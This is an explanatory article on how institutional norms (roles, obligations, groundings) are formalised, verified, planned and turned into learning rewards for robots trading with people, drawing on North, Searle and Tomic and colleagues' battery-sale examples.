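# Using Institutional Norms to Regulate Robots and Hybrid Human-Robot Markets

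## What are norms and institutions, and why apply them to machines?

Institutional norms for machines are explicit rules for how robots and computer programs deal with one another and with people. Researchers in robotics and in multi-agent systems, where many programs or robots act in a shared environment, borrow the idea of an institution from economics and philosophy. They write down a social situation, such as a sale, as a set of roles and rules, then let machines, people or both fill the roles.

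### The rules of a sale

A customer takes a carton of milk from a shelf, pays the cashier and leaves. The customer fills the role of buyer, and the cashier fills the role of seller. A role is a position that different individuals can occupy, and its duties apply to whoever occupies it. Any buyer must pay, whether they are a regular or a stranger.

A norm is a rule about what someone in a given role must, must not or may do, or about how and when to do it. An obligation requires an action, as when the buyer must pay and the seller must hand over the goods. A prohibition forbids an action, such as the buyer taking milk without paying for it. A permission leaves the choice open, so the buyer may pay in cash or by card, and may put the milk back before paying. Other norms govern order and place, such as requiring payment before the goods change hands.

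An institution is a set of roles, actions, artifacts and norms that together define a social situation. Artifacts are objects described by their function in the institution, such as "goods" or "form of payment", rather than as a particular carton or banknote. *Norms, Institutions, and Robots* (Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti, 2018) describes a trading institution in which the buyer must pay and receive the goods; the seller must receive the payment and give the goods; the buyer must pay before receiving the goods; and there must be exactly one buyer and one seller. These norms don't refer to any particular person, shop or machine. A separate mapping, called the grounding, links the abstract terms to actual agents, behaviours and objects.

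### North: the rules of the game

The economic side of the idea comes from the economic historian Douglass North. His *Institutions* (1991) defines institutions as constraints that people devise to structure their political, economic and social dealings. Some are formal (constitutions, laws, property rights) and others informal (customs, taboos, codes of conduct). In his Nobel lecture, *Economic Performance through Time* (1993), he added to the definition how a society enforces these constraints, and compared institutions to the rules of a game whose players are organizations such as firms, trade unions and political parties. If the rules are separate from the players, a new kind of player, such as a robot, can in principle take part under existing rules, provided it can do what they require.

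North uses game theory to explain why traders need such rules. Self-interested people usually find it worthwhile to cooperate when they deal with each other repeatedly, know each other's past behavior, and are few in number. Cooperation is hard to sustain among many strangers who meet only once. Villagers can trade cheaply because they know each other well, but long-distance trade needed standard weights and measures, units of account, notaries and merchant courts. These lowered transaction costs, which are the costs of specifying what is being exchanged and enforcing the agreement. Such costs are large; in his Nobel lecture, North cites an estimate he made with John Wallis that the transaction sector took up 45 percent of US gross national product in 1970.

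As a contrast, he describes the Suq, the bazaar of North Africa and the Middle East, where traders have no published prices and only partly standardized measures, and haggle over every term of every deal. A shop with price labels spares the buyer most of that work. Robots and programs from different makers, whose programmers have never met, are much more like North's strangers than his villagers, so his argument for explicit rules applies to them fairly well.

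A market's rules can be clear and still be bad. North did not think that institutions are usually efficient. People with the bargaining power to write formal rules tend to write them in their own interest, and North thought most societies in history got stuck with arrangements that never developed into the impersonal exchange on which modern growth depends.

### Searle: what counts as paying

A rule that the buyer must pay presupposes that something counts as a payment. The philosopher John Searle set out to explain how something can count as one. In *What Is an Institution?*, Searle (2007) defines an institution as any collectively accepted system of rules that enables people to create institutional facts. He says these rules typically take the form "X counts as Y in C", where C is a context.

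His standard example is the twenty-dollar bill. A knife cuts because of its physical structure, but the bill works as money only because people collectively accept it as money. In the shop the formula applies twice, because a piece of paper counts as money and handing it across the counter counts as paying. Handing it to a grandchild on a birthday counts as giving a present. Searle calls a function that depends on such acceptance a status function. He holds that status functions carry rights, duties and permissions, which he calls deontic powers. For example, once the seller has taken the money, the buyer has a right to the milk.

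The formula is useful for robots because a robot has no motor command for "pay". It may have one for holding out an object in its gripper, and somebody has to specify that holding out a banknote during a sale counts as paying. Tomic and colleagues interpret their grounding as assigning an institutional status to ordinary behaviours and things. The designer supplies this relation in advance, so the robot need not believe anything about money. The robotics models adopt the formula but leave collective acceptance to the people around the machine. They therefore require much less than Searle's account, in which collective acceptance alone creates institutional status. Searle also thinks that, as far as anyone knows, only humans can act on an obligation against their own desires.

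Electronic payment is a slightly awkward fit for the formula. Searle once allowed that the physical thing that counts as money might be only a blip on a computer disk. The philosopher Barry Smith objected, in an exchange with Searle titled *The Construction of Social Reality*, that the blip represents money rather than counting as money, much as a ledger entry represents gold in a safe. The dispute matters little for the design of a trading machine, because on either view a designer can specify that sending a certain message counts as paying.

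A second, more important dispute is about whether constitutive rules, which have the form "counts as", reduce to regulative rules, which have the form "do X". The philosophers Frank Hindriks and Francesco Guala argued that they do. In their simplified example, land ownership amounts to two instructions: use the land if you occupied it first, and do not use it if the other party did. Searle (2015), in *Status functions and institutional facts*, replied that no right follows from these instructions. An owner does not have to use the land, and it is property because the owner has a right to it.

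Tomic and colleagues' formal sale does not fit neatly into either position. It has regulative rules (the buyer must pay, and must pay first) and a "counts as" relation in the grounding. But it has no term for the buyer's ownership of the goods after the sale, and on Searle's account that right would be the whole point of the transaction. The omission is harmless for getting two agents through an exchange in the right order, but it would matter in a market where goods are resold or where somebody disputes who owns them.

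### From traffic laws to institutional robotics

Searle denies that driving on the right is an institution like money, because the rule regulates something people could do anyway and creates no new rights. But early work on rules for robots was about traffic. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, started from a plan to fill a building at Stanford University with a hundred or so mobile robots, each programmed by a different member of the department. They considered two obvious ways to keep the robots out of each other's way and rejected both as general solutions. A single programmer could plan every robot's movements, but no one person would control all the machines, and adding a robot would require reprogramming the rest. Or the robots could resolve each conflict as it arose, by negotiating or appealing to a central controller, but they would risk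 negotiating at every step or overloading the controller.

Their alternative was a social law, a restriction that every programmer adopts in advance and can assume the others have adopted. If all robots keep to the right of the path, no two collide head-on, and nobody has to negotiate. They credit the idea to earlier work by Yoram Moses and Tennenholtz.

They then proved what such laws can achieve on an idealized grid of n rows and n columns. The first law they tried makes every robot follow one fixed circuit through the whole grid. This prevents collisions even if the robots have no sensors, but on a grid of 100 by 100 a robot may have to travel nearly 10,000 steps to reach the square next to it. A more elaborate law assumes that robots can detect others one square away. Robots travel on a coarse network of one-way lanes, give way at junctions to whichever robot arrived first, and follow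 a prescribed route inside each block between the lanes. Collisions remain impossible, and on a large grid with comparatively few robots, a trip that would take n time units on an empty grid takes at most about 3n.

In Shoham and Tennenholtz's general model, a social law is a set of constraints, each of which forbids an action whenever a given condition holds. In the simplest version, the same prohibitions apply to every robot. A stricter law makes the other robots easier to predict but leaves each robot with fewer ways to reach its own goals. Shoham and Tennenholtz showed that finding a useful law automatically is NP-complete in general, so no known method solves every case without the computing time growing impractically fast as the problem gets larger. They also identified restricted cases in which the problem is tractable.

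This model does not fit a sale in two ways. Buyer and seller need different duties, whereas a rule of the road treats all drivers alike. The model's guarantees also hold only if all programmers obey the law, which is a lot to assume of traders with money at stake.

In their survey of research on normative multi-agent systems, Tomic and colleagues explain that deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, became the field's main tool because it can describe behaviour that is illegal but possible. Ordinary problem specifications leave illegal behaviour out. MOISE, a framework from 2000, described an organization's roles, groups and links independently of the agents that would fill them. ISLANDER, a design tool for "electronic institutions", let designers specify software environments in which agents could not break the rules. Blocking forbidden actions in this way is called regimentation,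 whereas enforcement leaves them possible but attaches consequences. According to the survey, researchers broadly agree that in an open system, where agents come from many sources, some agents may break a norm whenever doing so leaves them better off even after the penalty.

Silva and Lima (2007), a philosopher and a roboticist in Lisbon, brought the idea back to robots in *Institutional Robotics*. They objected to the popular view that order among robots should emerge from simple local interactions, drawing on simulations of games from experimental economics. In one game, each player picks one of 16 colours and earns more when more players pick the same one. The players soon converge. In a variant, some colours are secretly worth up to 16 times more than others, and the group tends to settle on whichever colour gained an early lead. A player who can see a better option gains nothing by switching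 alone. In a third game, players put money in an envelope and announce how much they contributed, and the organizers multiply the pool and share it out according to the announcements. Real contributions fall towards zero while announced contributions stay near the maximum.

These results show that groups can settle into arrangements that none of their members want. They are weaker evidence that institutions can solve this problem, because Silva and Lima report no run in which the players had an institution.

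A roadmap paper proposed controlling a group of robots through a network of institutions, drawing on the institutional economics of Geoffrey Hodgson. It defines institutions broadly, so a convention, a team, a role or a physical object can be one. For example, a wall between two buildings enforces a ban on visiting the neighbours, provided the robots cannot climb. Roles matter most when one agent's act has effects for others. A priest's words and gestures marry two people only because the community recognizes him as a priest. Fines and loss of reputation can help enforce the rules. Institutions are also generic, in that nobody designs them for a specific set of robots. The paper left implementation for later. *Institutional Robotics Institutions for Social Robots* then reviewed the first experiments and applied the approach to lasting interactions between many people and many robots.

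The case for explicit norms is partly about cost. Manufacturers do not know which social settings their robots will end up in, and Tomic and colleagues argue that building a robot around the norms of one setting would be uneconomical and would restrict its use elsewhere. If the norms are described separately, the same trading rules can be reused for another robot or another shop. Shared rules also reduce the need for communication, as the traffic laws did, and make behaviour easier for both people and machines to predict.

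In *Towards Institutions for Mixed Human-Robot Societies*, Tomic, Wasik and colleagues (2018) hypothesize that people take better to robots that follow their norms, but leave the user study that would test this to future work.

### Kinds of agent and kinds of market

An artificial agent is a robot or program that chooses its own actions to achieve a goal. How hard it is to give an agent norms depends on how it is built. A physical robot has to recognize, reach and hold goods, so it can fail to meet an obligation because of poor vision or a weak grip. A trading program acts by sending messages, such as bids and offers, to a market's computer. The market's format defines which messages count as bids, so the program avoids most of the robot's problems with perception. A language-model agent makes its decisions using a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce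 more text. Its designer can state a norm in plain English instead of formal notation, but the agent may not comply.

In a market where only people trade, such as a village fair, law and custom developed around human traders. In a market where only programs or robots trade, someone may be able to design the rules and the traders together. In a hybrid market, people and artificial agents trade with one another, so the rules have to make sense to people and be precise enough for machines.

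The mix of traders affects how well North's remedies work. Ostracism restrains a merchant who must live among the people he cheated, but a bad reputation does little to restrain a program whose owner can restart it under a new name. This gives practical value to a modest requirement in Silva and Lima that every robot has a name and can identify at least some of the others by theirs. Most artificial traders also act on behalf of a principal, which is a person or firm. Merchants faced the problem of relying on an agent long before software existed, and North recounts that they sent a relative when they could not sail with their cargo.

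## How can one set of trading rules apply to robots, people and both together?

People who write rules for a mixed market cannot know in advance who will trade in it. Tomic and colleagues therefore separate the institution from the domain, which lists the agents, behaviours and objects present. When a robot replaces a human buyer, only the grounding, which links the two, has to change. In their worked example, a small humanoid robot called Nao buys a battery with cash from a woman named Sally.

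### The rules without the traders

In this framework an institution is a tuple, or ordered list, of four sets:

Institution = ⟨Artifacts, Roles, Actions, Norms⟩

The sale has two artifacts, PayForm (the form of payment) and Goods, and two roles, Buyer and Seller. Its four actions are Pay, ReceiveGoods, ReceivePayment and GiveGoods.

Most norms combine a qualifier with one or more statements. A statement is a triple of a role, an action and an artifact, such as (Buyer, Pay, PayForm). Another role can stand in the artifact's place, as in (Buyer, Pay, Seller). The qualifier turns the statement into a rule. Obligation norms have qualifiers such as "must". Modal norms have qualifiers such as "inside", "use" or "before", which regulate where, with what or in what order the agents act. A cardinality norm is simpler and sets the smallest and largest number of agents who may play each role. In this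 notation, the norms of the sale are:

- Must: (Buyer, Pay, PayForm), (Buyer, ReceiveGoods, Goods), (Seller, ReceivePayment, PayForm) and (Seller, GiveGoods, Goods).
- Use: the same four triples.
- Before: (Buyer, Pay, PayForm) comes before (Buyer, ReceiveGoods, Goods).
- Cardinality: exactly one Buyer and exactly one Seller.

### The shop and the grounding

The domain is a tuple of five sets:

Domain = ⟨Agents, Objects, Behaviours, Affordances, State variables⟩

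An affordance is a triple recording that an agent can perform a behaviour with an object. The agents in the example are Nao, Sally and a wheeled robot called a Turtlebot. The behaviours are give, take and moveTo, and the objects are cash, a credit card, a battery, a motor and a cash register. According to the list of affordances, Nao and Sally can each give and take everything except the cash register, and Nao can also move to the register. The list has no entry for the Turtlebot.

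State variables record what is happening at each moment. This example has eight, four each for Nao and Sally. For each agent, two variables record whether "give" is active and which object the agent is giving, and two record the same for "take". A state is one complete set of values for all the variables. A trajectory assigns a state to every time point in an interval, like a log of the sale.

The grounding has three parts, one each for roles, actions and artifacts:

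| In the institution | In the shop |
|---|---|
| Buyer | Nao |
| Seller | Sally |
| Pay, GiveGoods | give |
| ReceivePayment, ReceiveGoods | take |
| PayForm | cash |
| Goods | battery |

The same behaviour, "give", counts as paying when Nao does it and as delivering the goods when Sally does it, because they have different roles.

### What a norm means

The terms "must" and "before" have not yet been formally defined. Tomic and colleagues define a norm's meaning as the set of all trajectories that comply with it. In the formulas below, A(role) is the agents who play a role, B(act) is the behaviours that count as an action, O(art) is the objects that serve as an artifact, and I is the time interval. The symbol ∀ means "for every", ∃ means "there is at least one", and ∈ means "in".

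A trajectory complies with must(role, act, art) if:

∀a ∈ A(role) ∃b ∈ B(act) ∃t ∈ I: active(b, a) is true at t

In words, everyone who plays the role performs, at least once, some behaviour that counts as the action.

It complies with use(role, act, art) if:

∀a ∈ A(role) ∀b ∈ B(act) ∀t ∈ I ∃o ∈ O(art): if active(b, a) is true at t, then usedObject(b, a) = o at t

Whenever someone in the role performs a behaviour that counts as the action, they do it with an object that serves as the artifact.

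It complies with before((role₁, act₁, art₁), (role₂, act₂, art₂)) if, for all agents a₁ and a₂ in the two roles, all behaviours b₁ and b₂ that count as the two actions, and all times t₁ and t₂:

if active(b₁, a₁) is true at t₁ and active(b₂, a₂) is true at t₂, then t₁ < t₂

Every moment of paying comes earlier than every moment of receiving the goods.

None of the three types of norm would be very effective alone. The formula for "must" ignores the artifact, so Nao could fulfil its duty to pay by handing Sally a motor. "Use" closes that gap, but it restricts only behaviour that takes place, so a buyer who never gives anything complies with it. "Before" has the same weakness. If Nao takes the battery and never pays, there is no payment that could come too late, so the norm holds. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction. If nobody in the shop does anything, all four "use" norms and "before"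 are satisfied, and only the "must" norms fail. A rule that payment comes first therefore works against a shoplifter only when combined with a rule that the buyer must pay.

Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2019) fixed this in *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)* by redefining "before" so that it is fulfilled only if both actions occur in the right order. They also defined a separate set of violating trajectories, so a norm can be fulfilled, violated or neutral. An agent that performs the later action without having performed the earlier one violates "before" at once. The neutral verdict helps with checks made partway through, because it allows an unfinished sale to be treated differently from a broken one. Under the 2018 definitions, the result when Nao has paid and is still waiting for the battery is the same as if Sally had kept the money for good, because in both cases the buyer has not received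 the goods.

### Nao buys a battery

Before anyone acts, a designer can check whether the grounding is admissible, meaning that the agents are able to do what their roles oblige them to do. For each obligation the test is:

∀a ∈ A(role) ∃b ∈ B(act) ∃o ∈ O(art): (a, b, o) is in the list of affordances

For the buyer's duty to pay, Nao is the buyer, "give" counts as paying, and cash is the form of payment, so the algorithm searches the list for the triple (Nao, give, cash) and finds it. The other three obligations need (Nao, take, battery), (Sally, take, cash) and (Sally, give, battery), which are also in the list. There is also one buyer and one seller, as the cardinality norm requires, so the grounding is admissible.

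An able seller may still keep the money. Whether the agents did what they should is a question of adherence, and a trajectory adheres to the institution only if it complies with every norm. Tomic and colleagues compare two stories that differ only in the last step:

| Time | Completed sale | Cash handed back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody gives or takes anything | Nobody gives or takes anything |
| 2 | Nao gives cash | Nao gives cash |
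| 3 | Nao is still giving cash, and Sally takes it | Nao is still giving cash, and Sally takes it |
| 4 | Sally gives the battery, and Nao takes it | Sally gives cash, and Nao takes it |

In the completed sale, Nao and Sally each give once and take once, so all four "must" norms hold. Nao gives only cash and takes only the battery, and Sally does the reverse, so the "use" norms hold. Nao gives from time 2 to time 3 and starts taking at time 4, so "before" holds too, and the trajectory adheres to the norms.

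The story with the returned cash satisfies several of the norms. Both agents give and take, so every "must" norm holds, and Nao gives before it takes. The trajectory fails on use(Seller, GiveGoods, Goods). At time 4 Sally performs "give", which for a seller counts as GiveGoods, so the object must serve as Goods, and only the battery does. Tomic and colleagues reject the trajectory on this ground. By the same formula, Nao's side fails too, because Nao takes cash where the buyer should take goods. A bystander might call the episode a refund or a change of mind, but the model shows only that it is not a sale under these rules.

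### Other traders, same rules

Suppose Sally wants to buy the battery from Nao. The designer swaps the two role assignments and changes nothing else. The check now requires (Sally, give, cash), (Sally, take, battery), (Nao, take, cash) and (Nao, give, battery). All four are on the list, so a human customer and a robot shopkeeper can trade under the same norms.

The check fails at the first obligation when the Turtlebot is the buyer, because the list contains no object that the Turtlebot can give. This result applies to the buyer role, not to the Turtlebot in general. In another of the paper's examples, a children's game, one player must visit letters marked on the floor and say a word at them. A Turtlebot that can drive to the letters and speak can be assigned that role.

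Nao might also try to pay by card. It can do this because (Nao, give, creditCard) is on the list, but the trajectory breaks use(Buyer, Pay, PayForm) while cash is the only PayForm. If the designer adds the card to the grounding, the set of payment objects becomes {cash, credit card} and the same trajectory complies. A shop that starts accepting cards therefore changes what counts as payment, but not the rule that the buyer must pay.

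In a later revision of the paper, Tomic and colleagues tested the trading institution in a smart apartment with two Pepper robots, which are humanoids on wheels. They used coloured sponges instead of banknotes because sponges were easier to see and grasp. In one scenario, a Pepper stood at a table and watched two people trade, with a yellow sponge as payment and a blue one as the goods. A simple program turned the video into values for the state variables. When the buyer gave the yellow sponge and then picked up the blue one, the trajectory adhered to the institution. When the buyer picked up the blue sponge first, the trajectory violated the "before" norm, which sets the order of the two actions. In another scenario, a Pepper bought a battery box from a person, and in the last, the two Peppers traded with each other. The researchers used the same institution in every scenario and changed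 the grounding each time.

This is direct evidence that one set of rules can cover people, robots and a mixed pair, though under easy conditions. Tomic and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept. They supplied the grounding themselves, wrote the video program for the purpose, and assumed that people can perform every behaviour. The software could also send instructions to both robots in the all-robot pair, but only to the buyer when the seller was human, and that sale depended on the person cooperating.

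### Verification as a constraint problem

Checking the battery sale by hand takes a few minutes. So that a computer can check any case, Tomic and colleagues translate verification into a constraint satisfaction problem, which consists of variables, possible values for each, and constraints that rule out some combinations. In Sudoku, for example, the variables are the empty cells, the values are the digits, and the constraints forbid repeats. General-purpose methods exist for solving problems in this form, so a robot's programmers don't have to invent one for norms.

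In the translation, each state variable becomes a variable of the constraint problem, and its value is an entire history, such as "Nao's giving is off, on, on, off". Each norm becomes a constraint on these histories. Any choice of histories that meets all the constraints describes a trajectory that adheres to the norms. To verify a trajectory that a robot has observed, one adds constraints that fix each history to the recorded one. The problem then has a solution exactly when the observed trajectory adheres.

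Tomic and colleagues concede that the method is too complex to be practical in this raw form. An on-off variable has 2⁴, or 16, possible histories over four time points. Sampled ten times a second for a minute, it has 2⁶⁰⁰. They therefore assume that state variables are piecewise constant, meaning that each takes one of finitely many values, holds it for a stretch of time, and then switches. The computer creates one variable per stretch and no longer examines every time point. Nao's giving then has three entries (off at time 1, on from 2 to 3, and off at 4), and it would still have three if time were sampled a thousand times as often. To check that one action comes before another, the computer compares the end of one stretch with the start of the other. In this example, paying ends at 3 and receiving starts at 4, so the norm holds.

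Planning and scheduling software commonly makes the same assumption. It works very well for a variable like "Nao is giving", but less well for a robot's distance from a customer, which changes constantly. The designer has to divide such a quantity into bands, as the paper does when it records a football's position as the back half, the front half or the goal area. A norm about distance can then be no more precise than the bands.

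The translation can also unintentionally change a norm's meaning. The definition of "use" allows the object to change from moment to moment, as long as it always serves as the right artifact. The constraint in Tomic and colleagues' later revision requires a single object across all the periods in which an agent performs the behaviour. Where both cash and cards count as payment, a buyer who pays half in cash and half by card satisfies the definition but violates the constraint. The battery example doesn't reveal this difference because only one object counts as payment there.

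Verification is the case in which everything is known: institution, grounding, domain, trajectory and the meaning of the norms. Tomic and colleagues obtain a family of other problems by leaving one or two of these unknown. The examples in this table apply their categories to a sale:

| Problem | What is unknown | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Only whether the trajectory adheres | Did Nao and Sally complete a sale? |
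| Grounding | An admissible grounding | Who in this shop is able to be the buyer? |
| Planning, traders fixed | An adherent trajectory | What should Nao do, and in what order? |
| Planning, traders open | A grounding and an adherent trajectory | Which robot should buy the battery, and how? |
| Recognition | The grounding behind an observed trajectory | Which of these two people is the seller? |
| Relational learning | The meaning of a norm | Judging by past sales, what does "using" a form of payment involve? |
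| Institution learning or recognition | The institution and its grounding | Are these people conducting a sale or playing a game? |

The paper works out verification, treats planning more briefly, and only defines the rest, including recognition. Recognition would matter a good deal in a real market. The Pepper robot that watched the sponge trade already had a list of who was buying, who was selling and which sponge was money. A robot that enters an unfamiliar shop has to work out this grounding itself. If it mistakes the seller for the buyer, it can apply the rules correctly and still judge an honest sale to be a breach.

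### How general are the rules?

The rules carry over more easily from one trader to another than from one way of selling to another. In the 2018 institution, the buyer pays and then receives the goods, as is normal at a counter. Tomic and colleagues gave their 2019 robot, Robby, a "Store" institution in which the buyer gets the goods first and then pays at the proper place, as is normal in a self-service shop. A self-service customer who takes milk off the shelf on the way to the till breaks the 2018 rule if picking it up counts as receiving it. The designer can either write a different institution, as in 2019, or ground ReceiveGoods in a later behaviour, such as leaving the shop with the milk, so that the grounding reflects the local custom and the text of the rules stays the same.

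For each new domain, somebody still has to list the affordances, choose the grounding, provide sensors or records for the state variables, and define each qualifier in terms of those variables. A qualifier's definition may change between domains, so the same written norm can require different tests. The general version of "at" requires an agent's position to equal an object's position. For the children's game, Tomic and colleagues redefined it so that the position where a player says a word must match the letter the player uses.

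The same game shows how easily a formula can differ from the English sentence it stands for. The paper explains that one player, the runner, must say a word for each letter at least once. The formula for "must" requires only that the runner say some word at some time, so a runner who stops after one letter complies. The list of affordances also contains a slip. The other player, the catcher, must catch the runner, and under the paper's definition this requires an affordance that links the catcher, a behaviour and the runner. The printed list instead links the catching robot's behaviour to the floor, which contains the radio tags that the robot follows. The paper calls the grounding admissible, but an algorithm that applied the definition literally would reject it. These slips don't matter in a laboratory game whose designers know what they meant, but they would if other people relied on the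 formal text.

In other places the rules are too strict for ordinary sales. Every "give" by a seller counts as GiveGoods, so whatever Sally gives must be the battery. She breaks the norm if she gives Nao change or hands back a credit card. "Before" causes a similar problem with repeat purchases. If Nao pays, takes a battery, pays again and takes another, the second payment comes after the first battery, so a trajectory that covers both purchases fails. It has to be split into two, one for each sale.

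The designer could repair these faults by grounding the return of change in a separate behaviour. Alternatively, the institution could adopt "mustUse", a qualifier from the 2019 paper that combines "must" and "use" and requires the agent to perform the action with the right object at least once. Sally could then give change as long as she also gives the battery at some point, and handing back only cash would still not satisfy the norm. However, she could also give Nao anything else.

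In the 2018 version, the role grounding is a function from agents to roles, so it cannot represent a dealer who buys from one person and sells to another. The later revision and the 2019 paper replace the function with a relation, which lets an agent hold several roles but also lets the designer make Nao both buyer and seller in the same sale. That grounding passes the admissibility check, since each role has exactly one agent and Nao can give and take both cash and batteries. But no trajectory could adhere to it, because Nao is obliged to give something, yet may give only cash as buyer and only the battery as seller.

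This grounding is admissible but useless, though the contradiction depends on the details of the example. If Nao paid by electronic transfer, which is a different behaviour from handing over a battery, it could sell the battery to itself and comply with every norm, because none of them requires the buyer and seller to be different. Market operators worried about fake trades would have to add that requirement.

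The institution describes a single sale between one buyer and one seller, but a market has many sales under way at once. The norms don't require the cash that Sally takes to be the cash that Nao gives. This does no harm when they are the only two present, but at a crowded stall Nao might pay one seller while Sally collects from another customer, and every "must" norm would still be satisfied. Writing must(Buyer, Pay, Seller) would not help, because the formula for "must" ignores the third element of the triple. The domain would need a state variable for the recipient and a qualifier that refers to it. Tomic and colleagues leave for further work the question of how several institutions in force at the same time relate to each other. Their example is a game played at a school, where the children are still subject to the school's rules.

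The formal sale also omits things traders argue about, including price, quality and delivery time. In the story that opens the later revision, a robot and a clerk named Sally agree on the type of battery and its price, but the formal institution has no term for a price. It treats cash as an object without an amount, so a single coin would count as payment. It also doesn't distinguish a dead battery from a charged one. Because there is no deadline, a seller who delivers a year later still complies if the record covers that period.

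The framework can express most of these. Since a norm can stand for any set of trajectories, a designer could add a variable for the amount paid and a qualifier that compares it with the amount the seller quoted. Tomic and colleagues mention deadlines and minimum durations as norms that would narrow the set of adherent trajectories. Quality is harder to include because a sensor or inspector has to establish it before a rule can refer to it.

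Under this definition of meaning, a permission adds nothing to the check, because permitting something, such as paying by card, rules out no trajectory. A permission would matter only if it could override another norm, for example by letting regular customers pay at the end of the month even though buyers in general must pay first. The definition of adherence doesn't let one norm override another, because it requires a trajectory to comply with all of them.

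The rules include no penalties. In the later revision, Tomic and colleagues leave sanctions to future work, saying that their importance for robotics is unclear. If Sally runs off with the money, a robot that uses this institution can establish that the sale did not adhere to its norms, but there is no rule for what should happen next.

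## How does a robot turn obligations into behaviour?

The formulas for the battery sale show whether a finished record complies with the norms, but a robot sent to buy a battery has to decide what to do next. Researchers have tried planning, in which a program works out a compliant course of action before the robot moves, and learning, in which the robot tries actions many times and receives a reward when it complies. Neither guarantees compliance, so some designs add a separate component that checks each action before the robot performs it.

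### Planning a compliant course of action

A planner is a program that searches for actions that lead to a goal. Tomic and colleagues use one that builds a timeline for each state variable and searches for a set of timelines that meets every constraint. Norms are already expressed as constraints on such timelines for verification, so the researchers could write them into the planner's domain description. The planner then accepts only adherent trajectories. It rejects a plan in which the buyer never pays, just as it would reject one in which a robot is in two places at once.

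They demonstrated this with the children's game of runner and catcher. At each letter on the floor, the runner has to say a word beginning with that letter before moving on. The runner loses if the catcher arrives before the word is said, and wins after visiting all the letters. A Turtlebot played the runner, and another wheeled robot, an MBot, played the catcher. The MBot could only follow a trail across radio tags in the floor, which led it to the tag reader. The tag reader could be placed underneath a robot or in a special shoe, so the MBot could chase a robot or a person in the same way.

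A program called the Institution Manager produced the plan and sent it to both robots. Four seconds into the game, the Turtlebot was driving to the letter D and the MBot was following its trail. The researchers then made a child the runner by changing one entry in the grounding, and left the game's norms unchanged.

Tomic and colleagues report no measurements from this demonstration, such as how many games the robots played or how often a plan failed. The version with the child is also a weaker test of planning, because a planner cannot make the child carry out the moves it includes in a plan.

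The plan also requires no more than the norms do. "Must" requires only that the matching behaviour be active at some point, so a catcher that follows the trail complies even if it never catches anyone. That suits a game, but a seller who tries to deliver and fails would also comply. In their 2019 paper, Tomic and colleagues suggest that more demanding applications could use a state variable for whether the behaviour succeeded, instead of whether it was active.

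### Vague norms and real corridors

A robot's planner needs a distance in metres, which a norm like "keep a comfortable distance" doesn't specify. *Towards Norm Realization in Institutions Mediating Human-Robot Societies* (Wasik, Tomic and colleagues, 2018) describes how to turn such norms into settings for behaviours the robot already has. For each norm, the designer writes rules for when the norm is active, which settings it affects, what values they take, how the behaviour applies them, and how to test whether the norm was followed.

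The robots guided visitors along a corridor. The distance norm is active while the visitors follow the leading robot. It adjusts a "repulsive field" around each visitor, a term in the other robot's steering that pushes that robot away more strongly as it gets closer to the visitor. The field extends 1.6 metres from an adult and 2.2 metres from a child, and the robot complies with the norm as long as it stays outside the field.

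Each of the 20 runs had two participants. A robot called the Leader drove ahead, wearing a scarf so that people could tell it apart, and a robot called the Follower accompanied the group. In the next room, the Leader became an assistant and drove up to objects while a Pepper robot, the Tutor, described them. A planner had fixed the order of these activities beforehand, and the norm settings governed only the robots' positions.

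On average the Follower kept the required 1.6 metres from the visitors, although an average can hide breaches in individual runs. Another norm required the Follower to keep its place in a formation with the visitors behind the Leader. Wasik and colleagues counted this norm as satisfied while the formation error was at most 0.65 metres, the diameter of the robot. The guidance phase lasted about 24 seconds. After a three-second start-up, the norm held for only about five seconds before the error rose and settled at around 1.5 metres. Judging by the logs, it seems the Follower could not keep up because the researchers had limited its speed to 1 metre per second for safety. An admissibility check would have missed this problem because it does not cover speed.

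In ten further runs, the researchers asked a single participant to stop following for about five seconds. When the gap to the Leader exceeded 3.2 metres, the norms for ordinary guidance switched off and two others switched on, requiring the Leader to wait and the Follower to encourage the participant to return. The Follower did this by moving in towards a distance of 1.0 metre, which the researchers had classed as intrusive for an adult. When the participant rejoined the Leader, the original norms applied again. Wasik and colleagues illustrate this with a representative run and do not give compliance rates for all ten.

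The 40 participants in the two-person runs also rated the robots on a five-point scale. They found the Follower, the only robot that explicitly acted on social norms, the least natural and least understandable of the three, and didn't notice that it was following norms. The Tutor received the highest scores. Half the participants had heard an explanation of the robots' roles beforehand, which made no significant difference.

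Tomic, Wasik and colleagues had hypothesized that people respond better to robots that follow their norms, and these ratings are evidence against that. The ratings don't test the hypothesis cleanly, though, because the Tutor talked about interesting objects while the Follower hovered beside people in a corridor, and nobody rated a Follower that ignored the norms. Wasik and colleagues conclude that designers should check norms against users' expectations for each application. Because the norms are explicit, a designer can revise them without rewriting the robot's behaviours.

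### From norms to rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and receives a number called a reward. It gradually adjusts its policy, the rule that links what it senses to what it does, to collect more reward over time. Deciding what earns a reward usually takes a lot of engineering by hand. In 2019 Tomic and colleagues generated the reward from an institution's norms.

Their simulated robot, Robby, has to obtain a pack of batteries from a store. The Store institution has three norms:

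- The buyer must get an object that counts as goods.
- The buyer must pay at the place for paying.
- The buyer must get the goods before paying.

At any moment, each norm is fulfilled, violated or neutral. There are therefore nine possible transitions between one check and the next, counting those where the state stays the same, and the designer can attach a reward to each. Tomic and colleagues describe three schemes for assigning these rewards.

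The simplest reward scheme gives the robot 1 when all the norms are fulfilled and 0 otherwise. This rewards exactly what the designer wants, but a robot that starts by moving at random may go a very long time without receiving a reward. When it does succeed, it has no information about which of its steps mattered. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

Another scheme gives a fixed reward each time a norm is fulfilled, possibly with a fixed penalty for a violation. This guides the learner along the way, but the learner can get stuck on a routine that breaks a norm. In a longer version of the institution, Robby must also leave through the door and must pay before leaving, and each of the five norms might earn 0.2. If Robby pays at the till, then picks up the batteries, then leaves, it breaks the rule that the goods come before payment but fulfils the other four norms, earning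 0.8 out of 1.0. Most small changes to this routine lower the reward, so the learner may settle on it and never find the correct order. A fixed penalty reduces the total, but Robby still earns the later rewards.

The dynamic scheme makes rewards depend on what has already happened. In the version that Tomic and colleagues tested, all norm rewards stop after any violation, so Robby gets no further norm rewards if it pays too early. Full adherence still earns Robby the extra reward of 1, which brings the maximum to just under 2 after a small penalty for every step. In a variant, the simulation restarts immediately after a violation, which saves time because Robby cannot correct an early payment later in the same episode.

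### Robby's lessons

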